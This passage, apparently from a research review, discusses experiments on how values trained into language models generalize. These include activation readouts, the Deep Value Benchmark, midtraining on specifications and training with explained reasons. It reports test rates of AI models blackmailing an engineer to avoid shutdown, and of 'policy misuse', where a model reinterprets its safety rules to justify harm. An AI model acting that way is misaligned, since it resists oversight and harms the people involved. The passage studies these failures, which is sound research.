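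These scores come from activations averaged over the whole response, so the composed readouts detect how the model resolved a conflict after it has done so. In a different test, the researchers predicted violations before the model started writing, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.88. But those readouts used scored examples of the pair they were predicting, and a predictor given only the value that the instruction favoured reached about 0.7.

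The common direction appears to affect what a model writes. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the researchers pushed the activations one way and then the other along directions composed without examples of the target pair. The balance between the two values, on a scale from −100 to 100, changed by an average of 42.8 points, compared with 59.0 for directions fitted to the pair and 3.2 for random ones. It moved the intended way for all eight pairs tested, though the change was small for honesty against wellbeing.

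Composition failed most clearly for values that appeared in only one pair. In the original ten pairs, privacy conflicted only with autonomy, and fairness only with helpfulness. The researchers used these pairs to predict the directions of the readouts for several new conflicts. They were right about non-manipulation and wellbeing in the two larger Qwen models, but predicted the wrong sign of the difference for honesty against privacy and fairness against privacy. A readout with the wrong sign classifies a response that protected honesty as one that protected privacy.

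When they repeatedly resampled the requests, the predicted sign for honesty against privacy was right in only 12 percent of resamples for the largest Qwen model and 15 percent for Mistral, a model from another company. They then added six pairs of protective values to the data, still leaving out whichever pair they were predicting. This raised the figure to 97 percent for the largest Qwen model, but only to 51 percent for Mistral, which is no better than chance.

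## How values taught in training spread to new cases

The experiments on goals, harms and cakes measured trade-offs in finished models, whose training data nobody had chosen with those trade-offs in mind. When researchers write the training examples themselves, they know what the examples covered and what they left open, so they can test how the model applies a taught value to new cases.

### Values or surface features

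*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows models a series of choices by an imaginary user. In one series, the user chooses between AI tools for reviewing contracts. One tool tries to avoid harming people and adapts to each user. The other corrects its past errors and behaves the same way with everyone. The user always picks the first. The test question swaps the surface features, so one tool tries to avoid harming people but behaves the same way with everyone, and the other corrects its past errors and adapts to each user. The model has to predict which one the user would pick.

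The values included six of Ross's *prima facie* duties. The surface features came from twenty pairs that raters tended to regard as matters of taste. On average, the nine models chose the option with the user's preferred value 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models ranged from 23% to 40%, and larger ones did slightly worse overall. Changing the number of examples in the prompt between five, twenty and forty made almost no difference.

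The models were given the examples in the prompt, without any training, and predicted someone else's choice. The result is therefore about how models infer a person's values from a few decisions, and is only indirect evidence of how their own learned values generalize.

The benchmark doesn't contain a new trade-off either. Avoiding harm competes with correcting errors in every example and test question, and only the surface features paired with each value change. Let v be the strength of the user's preference for avoiding harm over correcting errors, and s the strength of the preference for adaptive tools over static ones. In an additive model, the examples show that v + s is positive, but the answer to the test question depends on whether v − s is positive. The examples don't determine that, so choosing by the surface feature is consistent with them. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that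 predicting the option with the preferred value is not always reasonable, and they think differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores.

A follow-up removed this ambiguity by telling the models to go by the value, but the average rose only to 0.33. The models could match options to values when the researchers named the values, so they seem to have trouble inferring the user's value from the choices. Asking the models to reason in writing lowered the average to 0.25, perhaps because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier and none had training in long reasoning, so newer systems may do better.

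### Training on one value at a time

Liu and colleagues did change the models' parameters. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work even when the user hopes for praise. For 49 of these, they could collect 4,000 pairs of responses per value in which one response clearly followed the value better. They preference-tuned four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on each set of pairs, and separately trained the models on 5,000 sample responses per value. Then they measured how far each trained model acted on all 66 values in 11,188 conflicts generated with ConflictScope.

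Their measure of spread is the share of the gap to a perfect score that training closes. Suppose a base model's average score for honesty is 0.6 out of 1. If training on another value raises it to 0.8, that closes half of the gap, so the spread is 0.5. If the score falls to 0.3, the model has lost half of its original score, and the spread is −0.5.

Training on a value closed an average of 26 to 42 percent of the gap for that value, depending on the model and method, but it also changed other values. In preference tuning of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gap for the trained value closed by an average of 33 percent, while the other values moved up or down by an average of 18 percent. If each value had its own separately adjustable weight, training on honest feedback would leave most conflicts between two other values unchanged. Some of the spread may occur simply because a conflict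 nominally between two values can easily involve a third.

The definitions of the values barely predict this spread. Liu and colleagues used a standard measure to compare the definitions' similarity in meaning, and the rank correlation between similarity and spread was 0.05. The best methods used activations. One of them takes a model's average activations on responses that support a value, subtracts the average on responses that oppose it, and compares the resulting directions for different values. Its correlation with spread was 0.45. The maximum possible was 0.89 rather than 1 because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on one value may affect a second more than training on the second affects the first.

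A correlation of 0.45 explains only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks. But the pattern is not random, since it was much the same across the four models and both training methods, with an average correlation of 0.76. Liu and colleagues also cite work by Lujain Ibrahim and others, who found that training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less accurate, though nothing in the definition of warmth suggests either effect.

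*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that after training on liberal or conservative conversations, models' answers shifted less as the questions became more distant in meaning from the training topics, although the shift also affected a test of gender bias. This seems to conflict with the previous finding, but the two are compatible. Similarity in meaning could predict well how far a lesson spreads across topics and still predict poorly which other values it will affect.

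Some sets of values are also more stable than others. Liu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 64 sets of six values, then inserted into the conversation a reply that violated the taught values, as if the model had written it. Models were more likely to return to their taught values when the six had similar activations (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' definitions had no significant effect.

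This study provides little evidence about how models learn to weigh values. When Liu and colleagues chose the 66 values, they removed "meta-traits" such as weighing different priorities in proportion to their importance. In the arm that used sample responses, the instructions for writing them gave the chosen value priority in every conflict, whatever the user asked, so the models were learning something close to a strict rule. A value taught with its exceptions could spread differently.

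### Demonstrations with and without reasons

Anthropic's researchers compared training on good behaviour with training on good behaviour plus the reasons for it. In their tests, an AI has a goal and discovers an unethical way to achieve it. For example, it could blackmail an engineer who is about to shut it down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and averaged the rate of unethical acts over three such tests. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

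| Further training | Unethical acts |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well and discusses its ethical reasons (about 30 million) | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples (about 85 million) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma (3 million) | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewriting step | 19% |

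To generate the responses with ethical reasons, the researchers told the AI to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, among other instructions, which they removed before training. The AI resisted temptation in both versions of the dilemmas, so its decision to resist does not explain the drop from 15 to 3 percent.

The advice is more interesting as a test of generalization because the AI's role and setting differ from those in the tests. In the advice examples, the user is tempted to break a rule and the AI only talks, while in the tests the AI itself is tempted and can act by using software. Both involve much the same conflict between a reasonable goal and an improper means. Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of similar dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth as much data, and it did better on a broader check for misbehaviour.

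Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that combining them seems to work best. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. In the final rewriting step, Claude revised each piece of advice while referring to the relevant part of the constitution, which could improve the recommendation as well as the explanation. The added instructions also encouraged openness and deference to people, either of which might reduce blackmail even if the model doesn't understand why it is wrong. A cleaner experiment would keep the recommendations identical and vary only whether reasons are included.

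The researchers also tried teaching the constitution through documents instead of conversations. They generated documents about it and stories about AIs that behave well, then trained a model on both before the usual training in conversation. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

### Two lessons from the same cheese

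*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly that background documents can change what a model learns from the same examples. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the training that shapes behaviour. At this stage, Li and colleagues train the model on many generated documents that discuss its alignment target, which they call a specification.

Li and colleagues wrote two specifications for an AI with the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One explained these tastes by a preference for affordable things and the other by a preference for American things. They midtrained one copy of a small Llama model on each specification, then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on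 economic and cultural questions. Copies midtrained on a specification but not trained on the cheese conversations showed weaker effects, so both stages of training contributed.

Like the contract examples in the Deep Value Benchmark, the cheese conversations don't show which feature matters. The documents name it. But Li and colleagues describe testing each value in a different domain. A choice between an expensive American car and a cheap imported one would be a harder test, because the two values would conflict.

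They then tried the method on dilemmas like the ones in the Claude experiments, using a specification that included an explanation of why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. Midtraining and training on conversations cut the rate of unethical acts from 68 to 5 percent in one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 54 to 7 percent in a newer one. Without midtraining, training on conversations that included written reasoning left the rates at 48 and 14 percent, though with enough of those conversations the newer model's rate came close to zero.

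A further comparison addressed explanations directly. Three specifications shared five rules. The first stated the rules alone, the second explained the values behind them, and the third, which was as long as the second, divided them into many subrules. Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour. The explanations had an advantage against one particular fault, which Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act:

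| Specification | Older Qwen model | Newer Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

So explanations may help partly because they are more detailed than bare rules, but the large difference in the older model suggests that this isn't the only reason.

### When later training disagrees

Midtraining looks less dependable in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). The models act as dispatchers who assign trading voyages to crews in an invented world. Some were trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a Charter, under which they consider a crew's skills and how much work it has already had, but never its price. Others were trained on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit by hiring the cheapest crew.

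The researchers then trained each model on 8,192 assignments. In the ambiguous version, the Charter's choice was always also the cheapest, so the examples fitted both aims. In a second version, 164 of the assignments, or 2 percent, favoured the aim opposite to the one in the documents. The tests used cases where the two aims disagree. These are the results for the largest model, which has about 110 billion parameters:

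| Assignments in training | Charter documents: follows the Charter | Profit documents: maximizes profit |
|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 90% | 92% |
| 2% favour the opposite aim | 13% | 46% |

The first row agrees with the cheese experiment. Baines and colleagues take the second as evidence that the effect is brittle, since 164 examples undid what 190 million tokens of documents had taught. The model's behaviour can be read more charitably. The other 8,028 assignments fit both aims, so the Charter explains 98 percent of the assignments and profit explains all of them. A learner looking for a rule without exceptions should choose profit. A learner that expected exceptions might keep the Charter, but it would need some sign of what set the 164 cases apart, and the examples contained none. In another version, a tenth of the assignments favoured each aim, and both aims weakened.

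The conflicting examples also changed how the Charter model responded to price. After ambiguous training, it kept choosing the Charter's crew at about the same rate as that crew became more expensive, as if the Charter had something like lexical priority. After training with the 2 percent of conflicting examples, it chose that crew much less often as the price rose. Its answers in conversation still showed about as much knowledge and endorsement of the Charter as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

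A second experiment tested whether documents can replace demonstrations. In the later training, the researchers demonstrated only five of the Charter's seven clauses, this time with examples that clearly followed the Charter. On the other two clauses, the largest model followed the Charter 53 percent of the time when it had been trained on the Charter documents, compared with 19 percent when trained on unrelated documents. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. Both gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. In a separate test with an invented programming language, models became less likely to follow the undemonstrated rules as training on the other rules continued.

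Defeasibility can't explain these failures, because the Charter is a strict procedure. It gives exactly one answer whenever any crew qualifies, and it settles ties by applying one criterion at a time. When a model fails to apply a clause that was described but not demonstrated, the failure is more like an error on SCAN than a misjudgment about when a promise can be broken.

Reinforcement learning weakened the documents' influence too. In one model, the Charter documents raised Charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised training, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the Charter and then chose the cheapest crew. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effect of their documents lasted, but their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Baines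 and colleagues rewarded assignments that fitted both aims. They cite an OpenAI study by Tomek Korbak and others, in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when models later learned to reason.

Baines and colleagues mostly did one training run per condition and worked in one main setting, and they acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods. Their results are still evidence against relying on midtraining to repair later training that is narrow or pushes the model in the wrong direction.

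### What an explanation might add

The cheese experiment shows that an explanation can settle which consideration a set of verdicts reflects. If values are defeasible, the verdicts also leave open when that consideration stops counting. Väyrynen's account of promises suggests that an explanation might help with this too, though none of these experiments tests the idea.

Suppose that in its training examples, the office assistant refuses requests for a colleague's home address "because he should decide who knows where he lives". If the colleague then asks the assistant to send his address to everyone invited to his party, that reason no longer applies, and the assistant could work this out from the explanation. A subrule about parties would also allow it to send the address, but only if someone had thought to write one.

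The explanation is less helpful when something outweighs the consideration instead of undercutting it. If the colleague has collapsed at home and an ambulance crew needs the address, his control over it may still matter, but the explanation doesn't show how much. Explanations may therefore teach a model more about when a consideration stops applying than about how much it weighs against others.

The tests of blackmail and sabotage can't show whether this happens, because the right answer is always to refrain. A model that had learned "never" as a strict rule would score as well as one that had also learned the reason. The closest evidence is the reduction in policy misuse, but in that case the models were citing exceptions that didn't exist. The opposite mistake is to keep applying a rule when the reason for it no longer applies, as InstructGPT often did in the stories about lines and pools.

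Researchers could test for both mistakes by training three copies of a model on the same requests and verdicts. The first copy would get nothing else, the second would also get subrules, and the third would also get explanations of the same length as the subrules. The test cases would come in pairs. In one case, the colleague has asked the assistant to share his address with the person who wants it. In the other, he has asked it to share his phone number, which looks similar but doesn't remove the reason for protecting his address. If explanations teach a model when a consideration stops counting, the third copy should do best on cases where the cancelling fact wasn't mentioned in training.

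All three copies might pass, because the model probably learned in pretraining that consent makes a difference to privacy. The experiment would work better with an invented rule that has an invented purpose, like the summer camp's ban on cannonballs.
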